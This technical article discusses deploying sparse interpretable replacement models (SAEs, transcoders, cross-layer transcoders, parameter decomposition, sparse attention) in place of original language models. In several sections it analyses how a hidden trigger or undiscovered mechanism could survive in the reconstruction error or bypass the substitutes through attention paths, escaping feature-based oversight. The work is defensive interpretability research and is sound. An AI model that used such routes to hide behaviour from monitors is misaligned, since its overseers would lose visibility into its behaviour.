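# Deploying an interpretable replacement model in place of the original neural network

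## What it means to run only the explained part of a network

A replacement model is a neural network made by swapping some internal parts of an original model for substitutes that people can interpret more easily. The substitutes work with features, which are learned directions or units that are each active on only a few inputs. Each feature is meant to stand for one concept, such as apostrophes or references to court cases. In practice, the features do not reproduce the original model's internal activity exactly, and the part they miss is called the reconstruction error.

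Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, build replacement models mostly to learn about the original model, and when they need an exact match they add back whatever the replacement misses. A more radical option is to leave the missing part out permanently and serve users from the replacement alone. If the original network contained an undiscovered mechanism that the features do not capture, that mechanism could no longer affect the output through the replaced parts. But the missing part also includes useful computation, so the replacement is usually weaker than the original.

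### Inside a transformer

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. It first turns every token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at a given position is called the residual stream. Layers add to this vector; they do not overwrite it. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, a typical layer makes two additions in turn:

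$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it (the attention pattern), then adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original width. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

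Anyone who has the weights can print every intermediate number, or activation, for any input. It is harder to work out what the numbers mean, and examining single neurons, the obvious approach, often doesn't help much. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds in several unrelated contexts.

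Their working hypothesis is that the cause is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore use more concept directions than it has dimensions, though two overlapping concepts interfere somewhat when they are active together. If each concept is rare, this seldom happens, and the benefit of representing more concepts outweighs the interference. A neuron is one axis of the space, so it responds a little to every concept whose direction partly points along that axis.

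### Rewriting an activation as a few features

If activations really are sums of a few concept directions, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, it turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of coefficients $c$ and then builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them:

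$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of the matrix $M$ is one feature $f_i$, and $c_i$ is the strength of that feature on this input. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

The squared distance pushes the approximation towards the original activation, while the penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them to zero. Increasing the constant $\alpha$, which sets the weight of the penalty, leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers therefore accept some of the error on purpose, so that they have fewer active features to examine.

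In a small open model, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active mostly on apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the score for "s" as the next token fell the most, as expected if the feature helps to complete "let's". Other features were active on the apostrophes in "we'll" and in "don't". Not all features were this easy to interpret. A language model wrote a short label for each feature, then used only the label to predict where the feature would be active on new text. For the first five features in one layer, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

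An SAE describes a state of the network. To replace a computation, one needs a transcoder, which has the same shape as an SAE but a different target: it takes in what an MLP layer takes in, and it learns to approximate what that MLP puts out. It can therefore stand in for the layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained one for a single MLP of Pythia 160M, another small open model, in the form

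$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the 32 most active of the 32,768 features and sets the rest to zero. The skip term is a linear map from input to output, added because it improved the fit without lowering the interpretability scores. It bypasses the features, so even this substitute has a part without labels.

Neither kind of training rewards readability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about SAEs, whose loss rewards reconstruction from a small number of active directions and would be just as low if no human could make sense of them. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and describing what they share. A label can pass a predictive test because it names something only correlated with what the feature does,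 and it may then fail when the data change.

### What changes when the remainder goes

Write $\varepsilon$ for the reconstruction error, so that

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

For a transcoder, $x$ in this equation is the MLP's output. To splice in a substitute is to insert $\hat{x}$ into the forward pass (the computation from input to output) where $x$ used to be. Suppose a later neuron receives the activation through a weight vector $w$. Its input changes as follows:

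$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot \varepsilon \quad \longrightarrow \quad w \cdot \hat{x}$$

Leaving out even a small reconstruction error can substantially change a neuron's input, as a made-up example shows. Let $x = (3, 1, 0.2)$, and suppose the active features account for the 3 and the 1, so that the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (3, 1, 0)$ and the error is $\varepsilon = (0, 0, 0.2)$. The error holds about 0.4% of the squared length of $x$, so the reconstruction is excellent as measured by the training loss. But if the neuron's input weights are $w = (0, 0, 10)$, it receives 2 in the original model and 0 in the replacement.

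$\varepsilon$ may contain computation that affects the network's output, because the loss measures squared distance, which counts every direction equally regardless of how heavily later layers depend on it. The neuron in the example might contribute to grammar, in which case the replacement writes worse English. Or it might be part of a trigger for some behaviour that the developers never wanted and never found, in which case the replacement is safer. Dropping $\varepsilon$ removes the neuron's contribution in either case, and the developers can do this without learning which case applies.

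The "explained" part that the replacement model keeps, $\hat{x}$, is whatever the substitute can write as features, whether or not anyone understands them. To test how well the features were understood, Paulo and Belrose replaced the half of their transcoder that computes which features are active with a language model, Llama 3 8B. Llama predicted how active each feature should be from its English label and the surrounding text. Paulo and Belrose then ran Pythia on the predicted values. With all the features simulated, Pythia did about as badly as when they set the MLP's output to zero.

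Sparsity explains much of this. Only 32 of the 32,768 features should be active on a token. A predictor that correctly rejects 99% of the inactive features would still activate more than 300 by mistake, and predictors using the labels rejected closer to 80%. A label can sound right to a reader and still be far too imprecise to compute with. The deployed system would therefore run on the features' numerical values, and an overseer would use the labels to interpret them.

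### Reading, explaining and running

The same substitute can serve three purposes, and evidence about one of them does not transfer automatically to the others.

An overseer can read it beside the original. The original model runs and users get its output, while an SAE receives copies of the activations and lists the active features, perhaps to raise an alarm when a worrying one appears. The reconstruction error does no harm to performance here because it never leaves the forward pass, but for the same reason anything hidden in it keeps its full effect. This remains true even when researchers edit the original through its features. Cunningham and colleagues did so on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should supply the other name. They replaced the activation $x$ with

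$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j) f_j$$

where $F$ is the set of features to edit and $\bar{c}_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on a sentence with a different name in it. Since $x$ contains $\varepsilon$, so does $x'$. The edit moves a few features and carries the remainder along untouched.

A researcher can also study the substitute as a simpler proxy for the original. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder, a variant whose features can contribute to the outputs of later MLPs as well as their own. They drew graphs of which features influence which on a given prompt. Šekrst and Geld discuss a result from this line of work in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature active as an intermediate step toward the answer,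 "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

The philosophical difficulty with a proxy, according to Šekrst and Geld, is that the explanation applies first to the proxy, and to the original only if the proxy is faithful. Matching outputs cannot establish faithfulness, since two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test. Šekrst and Geld grant that the Dallas experiment does better than output matching, because the researchers measured the effect of the swap on the original model. But the features the researchers manipulated still belonged to the transcoder.

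Running the replacement model instead of the original avoids this difficulty, because an account of how its features interact then describes the system that answers users, rather than being an inference about another network. If the replacement is unfaithful to the original, the result is worse performance, which operators can measure, rather than a misleading explanation of a network that works well. This seems to be the best reason to take deployment seriously as something distinct from better interpretability research. The benefit is limited, though, because the feature labels can still be wrong and the parts of the network that weren't replaced remain as opaque as before.

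### Why the error-corrected replacement cannot be deployed

Ameisen and colleagues used two models with confusingly similar names. One, the replacement model, is the original network with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction. It runs on its own and computes attention as usual. It performs noticeably worse than the original because each layer's errors feed into the next, and the transcoder soon receives inputs unlike any it was trained on.

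To study a particular prompt they therefore built something else, which Anthropic calls the local replacement model and which goes by the plainer name of error-corrected replacement here. It takes the attention patterns and the normalisation factors from the original model's own run on that prompt and holds them fixed. Then, at each layer and each token position, it adds back the difference between what the original MLP produced, $y$, and what the transcoder produced, $\hat{y}$:

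$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$$

Every activation and every output score now matches the original exactly. The match holds by construction, so it would hold for any transcoder, even a useless one. A reader who sees the claim without the equation could easily mistake this for evidence that Anthropic has an interpretable copy of its model that performs perfectly.

An operator cannot serve users from this object without also running the original model. Computing the error $y - \hat{y}$ requires $y$, which comes from running the original on the same text, as do the borrowed attention patterns. Each generated token adds a position whose errors and attention have not been computed, so the original would have to run again for every token. The operator would gain no safety from this arrangement, because the output is the original's output. If the original contains a hidden trigger that the features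 miss, the added errors include its full effect. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw, the errors appear as nodes with no incoming connections, so the graph shows how they influence everything downstream but not what produced them.

The error-corrected replacement is a sensible research tool. Its designers compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They note that matching outputs on the prompt does not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they perturb features and check whether both models respond alike. Results obtained with the error-corrected replacement therefore provide very little evidence about how well a deployed system would work without the correction.

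### How the idea developed

The idea of benefiting from a network without letting it act predates the sparse methods. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019), describes a plan called microscope AI. Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, credits the name to Nick Cammarata. Under this plan, people train a model to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. Olah's example was Google Translate, which a microscope user would study for its linguistic knowledge instead of using it to translate.

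Microscope AI keeps the opaque network out of decisions entirely, which is a stronger separation than a replacement model offers. This makes it less useful, because whatever the network has learned must pass through human understanding (or some other system) before it can be applied, and that is unworkable for millions of small decisions a day. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. In a later review posted under the essay, Daniel Filan used Go as a test case. He wrote that players had learned a great deal from watching strong programs choose moves, but that as far as he knew, nobody had extracted new knowledge of the game from the programs' internals.

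The same essay describes an idea of Olah's that is closer to a replacement model. He imagined something like reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that people can follow. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked what "faithful" could mean here. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, answered that an interpretable network should be able to act as a "drop-in replacement" for the original with no effect on final accuracy. He added that the team was not interested in interpretable approximations. Today's SAEs and transcoders fall short of that standard because they are approximations. Deploying them anyway would mean relaxing Goh's condition and deciding how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

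In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the clearest call to deploy something other than the trained network. They want powerful deployed systems to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification, on hardware that runs nothing else. They say such systems will generally not be neural networks, whose insides look too messy to verify. AI may write the code directly, or interpretability tools may extract it from a trained network.

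Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect running only the explained part to reduce performance. They argue that a network's strength is that its parameters are easy to improve in small steps, which matters only during training: "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." This is a reasonable argument about hardware and efficiency, but it does not show that a program short enough to understand or verify could do everything a language model can do. Someone could copy the weights into a source file and call it traditional software, but its behaviour would be no easier to understand. Tegmark and Omohundro bet that a much better replacement is possible, though in 2023 they had little evidence either way.

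Some evidence came the next year from very small networks. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) built a fully automatic pipeline that turns a trained recurrent network into a Python program. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The pipeline first looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then checks whether the hidden states fall into tight clusters that can stand for bits or whole numbers, tabulates how the network moves between them, and searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

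When the network was trained to add two binary numbers, its hidden states fell into four clusters, which correspond to an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program adds with a carry, as children learn to do at school. The team used a verification tool to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set. No sparse replacement of a language model comes with such a guarantee.

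The pipeline succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, succeeded on 30, and 13 of the pipeline's successes were tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had already learned perfectly, so every failure occurred during extraction. Some extractions failed because noise blurred the clusters. Others failed for a more fundamental reason. On tasks such as finding the most frequent digit, the network stored information in continuous quantities, which did not form clusters. Michaud and colleagues call the work a "modest first attempt" and list transformers among the things still to try.

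Program extraction succeeds only when the information it discards doesn't matter for the task. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the extracted program was right every time. Rounding a hidden state to the nearest cluster loses information, but a program that passes this test didn't need that information. Sparse replacement with an SAE or a transcoder, by contrast, always returns an answer, on any network, and the error can be any size.

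Paulo and Belrose call a complete rewriting of networks in a more understandable form the greatest ambition of mechanistic interpretability, and trace the idea to microscope AI. They point out that a transcoder can entirely replace the MLP it imitates, and suggest that in the limit one might rewrite every MLP layer this way. But their own experiment was meant to measure the quality of explanations, and they swapped in the rewritten layer because the damage it does is a good measure of how much the explanations leave out.

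Of these works, only Tegmark and Omohundro's proposes a system to deploy, and that system is verified code with no SAE or transcoder in it. Cunningham and colleagues read and edited the original model, and Ameisen and colleagues ran their replacement to understand the network it came from. Most of the figures relevant to serving users from a sparse replacement come from experiments like these, whose designers had no reason to make the replacement as capable as they could.

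## Where the substitute is inserted and what still bypasses it

Discarding the reconstruction error at one point in a network only helps if the same information can't reach the output another way. A graph of the network, with an arrow wherever one step's result feeds into another, shows whether it can. The substitutes form a complete cut if every path from the input text to the output probabilities crosses at least one of them. Information on any path that bypasses them arrives in its original form, however good the features are.

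In a transformer most things have a way round, because each step adds to the residual stream and leaves the existing contents in place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this to split the stream into everything added to it so far. The final vector is the token's embedding (the vector the model starts from) plus whatever each layer $l$ wrote through its MLP and its attention heads $h$, which work side by side, each with its own attention pattern:

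$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{l,h} \text{attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}^{l}$$

A path can go through or around each attention or MLP step. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and therefore 52 such steps and $2^{52}$ paths, of which $2^{26}$, about 67 million, avoid every MLP. Most of these probably carry very little, but the MLPs form a cut only if every path from input to output passes through at least one of them.

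### An SAE across the residual stream

Suppose a developer puts an SAE after layer 12 of such a model and splices in its reconstruction at every token position. Layers 13 to 26 then receive only the reconstructed vectors and the position of each token, which doesn't depend on what the text says. Their attention heads also get reconstructed vectors when they attend to earlier tokens. This is a complete cut, so nothing in that layer's reconstruction error can reach the output.

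The developer has to splice in the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at every token position. If they splice it in only at the latest token, attention heads in layer 13 can still attend to the unaltered vectors for earlier tokens and recover whatever the SAE removed.

A complete cut explains very little of the computation, though. Layers 1 to 12 determine which features are active, and layers 13 to 26 turn those features into text, both using the original weights. An overseer might see "Python" and "request for code" among the active features and still not know how the later layers determine whether the code will contain a bug. SAEs at more layers would provide more sets of features, but they wouldn't explain how the model gets from one set to the next.

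A small change to the substitute can also undo the cut. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, point out that one can turn a skip transcoder (a transcoder with an added linear map from input to output) into a "residual stream transcoder" by adding the identity matrix to its skip term:

$$x + f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_2$$

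This is inserted at the same point as a residual-stream SAE and has a similar name, but the term $(W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x$ generally passes the incoming vector along, including the parts that no feature describes.

### A transcoder for every MLP

With a transcoder in place of every MLP, the final vector becomes

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{l,h} \text{attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{l} \text{TC}^{l}$$

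where $\text{TC}^l$ is the output of the transcoder in layer $l$. This isn't a cut, since information can go from the embeddings through any chain of attention heads to the output without crossing a transcoder.

A hidden mechanism on such a route could still do a good deal. Once its attention pattern is fixed, a head is a linear operation that copies information from one position to another and re-encodes it, so any conditional behaviour must come from the choice of pattern (or from normalisation, which rescales the vectors). Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A model with two attention layers and no MLPs can complete it with "Sally", because a head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". A mechanism of that form, such as one that starts copying when a certain phrase recurs, would survive intact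 even if every MLP had a perfect transcoder.

Larger models also use attention for less mechanical choices. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that computation went through attention patterns. They report many cases in which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". If the replacement were deployed, this part of the system would still run unexplained.

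Transcoders do make the connections between MLPs much clearer. Dunefsky and colleagues show that a feature $i$ in one layer contributes the following amount to the input of a feature $j$ in a later layer at the same position:

$$z_i \,\left(f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}} \cdot f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes, and $f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction feature $j$ responds to. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt, apart from the effect of normalisation. If the influence travels through an attention head, it is also multiplied by the attention weight between the two positions, which changes with the prompt and which the transcoders do not explain.

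### Features that write to several layers

In layer $l$, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues used computes its feature activations $a^l$ from the residual stream $x^l$:

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l})$$

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The substitute for the MLP output then sums contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

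$$\hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a separate decoder matrix for each pair of source and target layers. This is meant to shorten the explanation. If the original model builds up one concept over five layers, five per-layer transcoders may each need a feature for it, whereas a CLT can use one feature that writes to all five layers.

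The same parts of the original network bypass a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) as bypass per-layer transcoders, because the CLT also replaces only the MLP outputs. But the CLT shifts computation within the replacement to earlier layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, with a budget of 360 active features per token. The split across layers was learned during training. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Much of the output of the final MLP's substitute therefore comes from features that became active several layers earlier, before the later attention layers had run.

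Zhuo and colleagues' selection rule pools the candidate features of all 36 layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores, so whether a feature in layer 1 is kept depends on the scores in layer 36. This isn't a problem in their setting, because they trained on activations stored from the original model, where all layers are available at once. In a replacement that runs alone, however, the scores in layer 36 depend on the output of the features already selected in layer 1. An operator would have to run the original first or switch to a rule that works one layer at a time, such as a fixed threshold for each feature. Zhuo and colleagues estimated such thresholds for a related variant, which also pools over the tokens in a batch, and the share of variance left unexplained rose from 26.98% in training to 29.04%.

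They also discard tokens with extremely large activations, in both training and evaluation, and almost all of these are the first token of a sequence. A deployed model can't skip its first token, and because other tokens often attend to it heavily, an error there could spread. The simplest fix would be to keep the original MLPs at that position. If every prompt begins with the same marker, those MLPs can't carry hidden information from the user's text, because the first position can't attend to later tokens and its activations are the same for every prompt.

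### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves, which lets them treat attention and MLPs alike. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a leftover:

$$W^{l} = \sum_{c} U_c^{l}\,(V_c^{l})^{\top} + \Delta^{l}$$

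Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the incoming vector points along $V_c$ and writes that amount in the direction $U_c$. There may be more subcomponents than the original matrix has rows or columns, so overlapping concepts can each have their own. $\Delta$ is the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents don't capture, and training pushes it to be small and unnecessary.

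Any one token should need only a few pieces. A second neural network, the causal importance function, gives each piece a value $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 0 means that removing the piece should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the model needs it. These values set limits on a mask $m$ that scales the piece:

$$W'^{\,l} = \sum_{c} m_c\, U_c^{l}\,(V_c^{l})^{\top}, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

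A needed piece always stays fully on, while an unneeded one can take any strength $r$ from zero to one. In training, some values of $r$ are drawn at random and others come from an adversarial optimiser that searches for the values that change the output most. The training loss penalises the KL divergence between the masked model's output and the original's, as well as marking many pieces as needed.

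VPD uses an adversary because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose two pieces shift the output by equal amounts in opposite directions. Removing both has no effect, so a simple test would classify both as unnecessary, but removing only one would change the output. VPD has a stricter requirement that every combination of unneeded pieces be removable, so both count as needed.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ever mattered, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. They did not split the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the start, or the unembedding matrix, which turns vectors into scores at the end.

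In theory, this covers far more of the network than a set of transcoders does. The only path that avoids all 24 matrices runs directly from the embedding to the output scores. Apart from normalisation, that path depends only on the current token, so one could write it out as a table.

The masked model can't run without the original. According to the appendix on the causal importance function, the function takes as input the original model's hidden activations just before each of the 24 matrices, so the original has to process the text first to determine which pieces to switch on. The function also uses attention in both directions, so a new token can change the importance values of earlier tokens. A transformer ordinarily generates text by processing each new token once and reusing its stored results for the old ones, but here the operator might have to recompute the masks for the whole text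 after every token.

Going by the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, the causal importance function has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the part of the model it masks. It also creates a separate path from the text to the output, which runs through the original model, the causal importance function and then the masks. A hidden trigger in the original model could in principle affect the answer by changing which pieces are on.

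Leaving every piece on and dropping only $\Delta$ removes this dependence. The result runs on its own and stays closer to the original, recovering about 82% of pretraining compute, compared with 8 to 27% for the masks that Bushnaq and colleagues tried. But with every piece on, each matrix is $W - \Delta$, an ordinary dense matrix, and the overseer no longer has a short list of pieces that account for a given answer.

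A developer might try to train a causal importance function that, at each layer, uses only the masked model's own activations from that layer and earlier ones. A threshold on how strongly each piece responds to its input would not be enough, because superposition makes pieces respond more often than they matter for the output, as Bushnaq and colleagues note.

### Replacing attention as well

People disagree about whether attention needs a substitute. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that an attention layer can usually be interpreted directly, because it computes an interpretable relation between tokens. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head draws on, but the multiple-choice example suggests that it is harder to see why the head attends to those tokens. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues,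 2025) cites earlier work that failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2.

He and colleagues suspect that attention has its own form of superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and one job is spread over several heads. They mention "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also take part in forming acronyms. Their substitute, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), has thousands of heads per layer, each of which moves a single number. Head $h$ computes this number at position $i$ by collecting a value from each earlier position $j$:

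$$z_i^{h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h}\,(w_v^{h} \cdot x_j)$$

He and colleagues trained Lorsa, much like a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the original attention layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active on each token. Each head reads one direction, $w_v^h$, from the tokens it attends to and sums the results, weighted by the attention weights $A_{ij}^h$, into a single number, $z$. Only the heads with the largest $z$ stay active, and each writes its $z$ back along one output direction.

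Some Lorsa heads are easy to describe. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the rest.

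Lorsa simplifies what attention moves between positions much more than how attention weights are set. A head sets these weights by comparing a query vector at one position with key vectors at others. He et al. wanted to reduce queries and keys to one dimension too, but performance dropped significantly when they made them narrower. They therefore kept the original width, 128 dimensions in Llama, and let groups of 128 Lorsa heads share the same queries and keys. They describe such a group as almost identical to an original attention head, apart from the sparsity of what it moves.

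The same team, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has since combined Lorsa with MLP transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* calls these combinations "Complete Replacement Models" and lets visitors generate graphs for one built on Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. For each Lorsa head, the graphs list the features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention weights.

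If such a model ran on its own, without error correction, the residual stream would contain only embeddings, constant terms and what the sparse units had written, so the queries and keys would depend only on these. This comes much closer than transcoders alone to routing everything through the substitute. Attention weights are still difficult to interpret because they depend on pairs of features, one at each position, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features. "Complete" therefore describes which layers have a substitute. Neuronpedia offers the resulting model for tracing circuits, not as a chatbot.

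Other researchers leave attention in place and try to make it easier to follow. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of interacting features and adds this information to its graphs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes the model's own attention sparse. Neither approach stops attention from carrying information around the MLP substitutes.

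Normalisation is easy to overlook because error-corrected replacements freeze it. *DifFRACT* (2026), for example, freezes it in a replacement for a diffusion model, which generates its output by removing noise step by step. A deployed replacement must compute the rescaling from its own residual stream, so a change in one feature slightly rescales everything the next layer receives.

The table lists what each design replaces and what it leaves in its original form.

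| Design | What it replaces | What stays original | Runs without the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE, one layer, all positions | The activation between two layers | All attention, MLPs, normalisation and embeddings, but no path round the SAE | Yes |
| Per-layer transcoders | Every MLP | Residual connection, attention, normalisation, embeddings; skip transcoders add a linear path | Yes |
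| CLT | Every MLP | Residual connection, attention, normalisation, embeddings | Yes, if feature selection works layer by layer |
| VPD with masks | Attention and MLP weights | Residual connection, attention formula, normalisation, embeddings | No |
| VPD with every piece on | Attention and MLP weights, minus $\Delta$ | As with masks, and the matrices are dense again | Yes |
| Lorsa and transcoders | Attention and MLPs | Residual connection, normalisation, embeddings; queries and keys keep their full width | In principle |

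### Size and running cost

Substitutes are wide, so one might expect them to be slow, but the size of a substitute and the work it does per token can differ a lot. In Gemma-2-2B the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and each MLP has 9,216 neurons. The MLP is gated, meaning that it has three weight matrices and not two, which gives

$$3 \times 2{,}304 \times 9{,}216 \approx 64 \text{ million weights}$$

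A transcoder with 16,384 features needs an encoder and a decoder:

$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 75 \text{ million weights}$$

A CLT with the same number of features per layer needs 26 encoders and, because each layer writes to itself and all later layers, $26 \times 27 / 2 = 351$ decoders:

$$(26 + 351) \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 14 \text{ billion weights}$$

Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model would take up about 5 gigabytes of memory, and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would take up 28.

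For each token, the encoder must score every feature to determine which are active, but the decoder only has to process the active ones. The estimates in the next table assume 32 active features per layer and count only the multiplications in the MLPs or their substitutes.

| MLPs or substitute in Gemma-2-2B | Features per layer | Weights stored | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLPs | – | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
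| Per-layer transcoders | 16,384 | 2.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| CLT | 16,384 | 14 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Per-layer transcoders | 131,072 | 16 billion | 7.9 billion |
| CLT | 131,072 | 114 billion | 7.9 billion |

With 16,384 features, even the CLT does less arithmetic than the layers it replaces. The break-even point is around 27,600 features per layer, where the encoder alone has as many weights as the MLP. Paulo and colleagues trained skip transcoders of the larger size in the table, 131,072 features, on this same model. Ameisen and colleagues used up to 30 million features across all layers for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

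Real hardware would probably not deliver the full saving, because picking a few columns from a huge matrix is less efficient than multiplying by a compact one, and different users' tokens need different columns. Zhuo and colleagues found that decoding only the active features made each training step 2.9 times faster, but this compares two ways of training a CLT, not a CLT with the original model. The memory requirement also remains. By the same arithmetic, their 32,768-feature CLT would have about 94 billion weights, for a model with 8 billion. Substitutes for attention add more, as a Lorsa layer has about eight times as many weights as the attention layer it replaces.

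Using the neurons that the model already has takes fewer resources. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only the most active neurons of an MLP, sets the rest to zero, and optionally adds small learned corrections, such as a skip connection from the MLP's input. It finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so a wide dictionary may partly relearn what was already there. Its stated aim is also closer to deployment than usual, since a replacement "should be capable of fully explaining behavior on its own". The operator still has to compute every neuron before discarding most of them, so the saving in arithmetic is modest.

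### Mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, doubt that transcoders can ever be large enough. The transcoder features that handle addition in their models resemble entries in a lookup table, with one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, another for 7 and 8, and so on. To capture everything a model computes in this way, they argue, would take an astronomical number of features. Their alternative, MOLT, replaces an MLP with a set of small linear maps that switch on and off:

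$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The gate $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. An active transform applies the matrix $U_t V_t$ to the input. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, but the direction of a transform's output depends on the input, so one transform can replace many table entries. Lindsey and colleagues got their best results from a mixture of ranks between 32 and 512, with many more small transforms than large ones. With that mixture, only about 200 transforms would use as many weights as a 16,384-feature transcoder for Gemma-2-2B.

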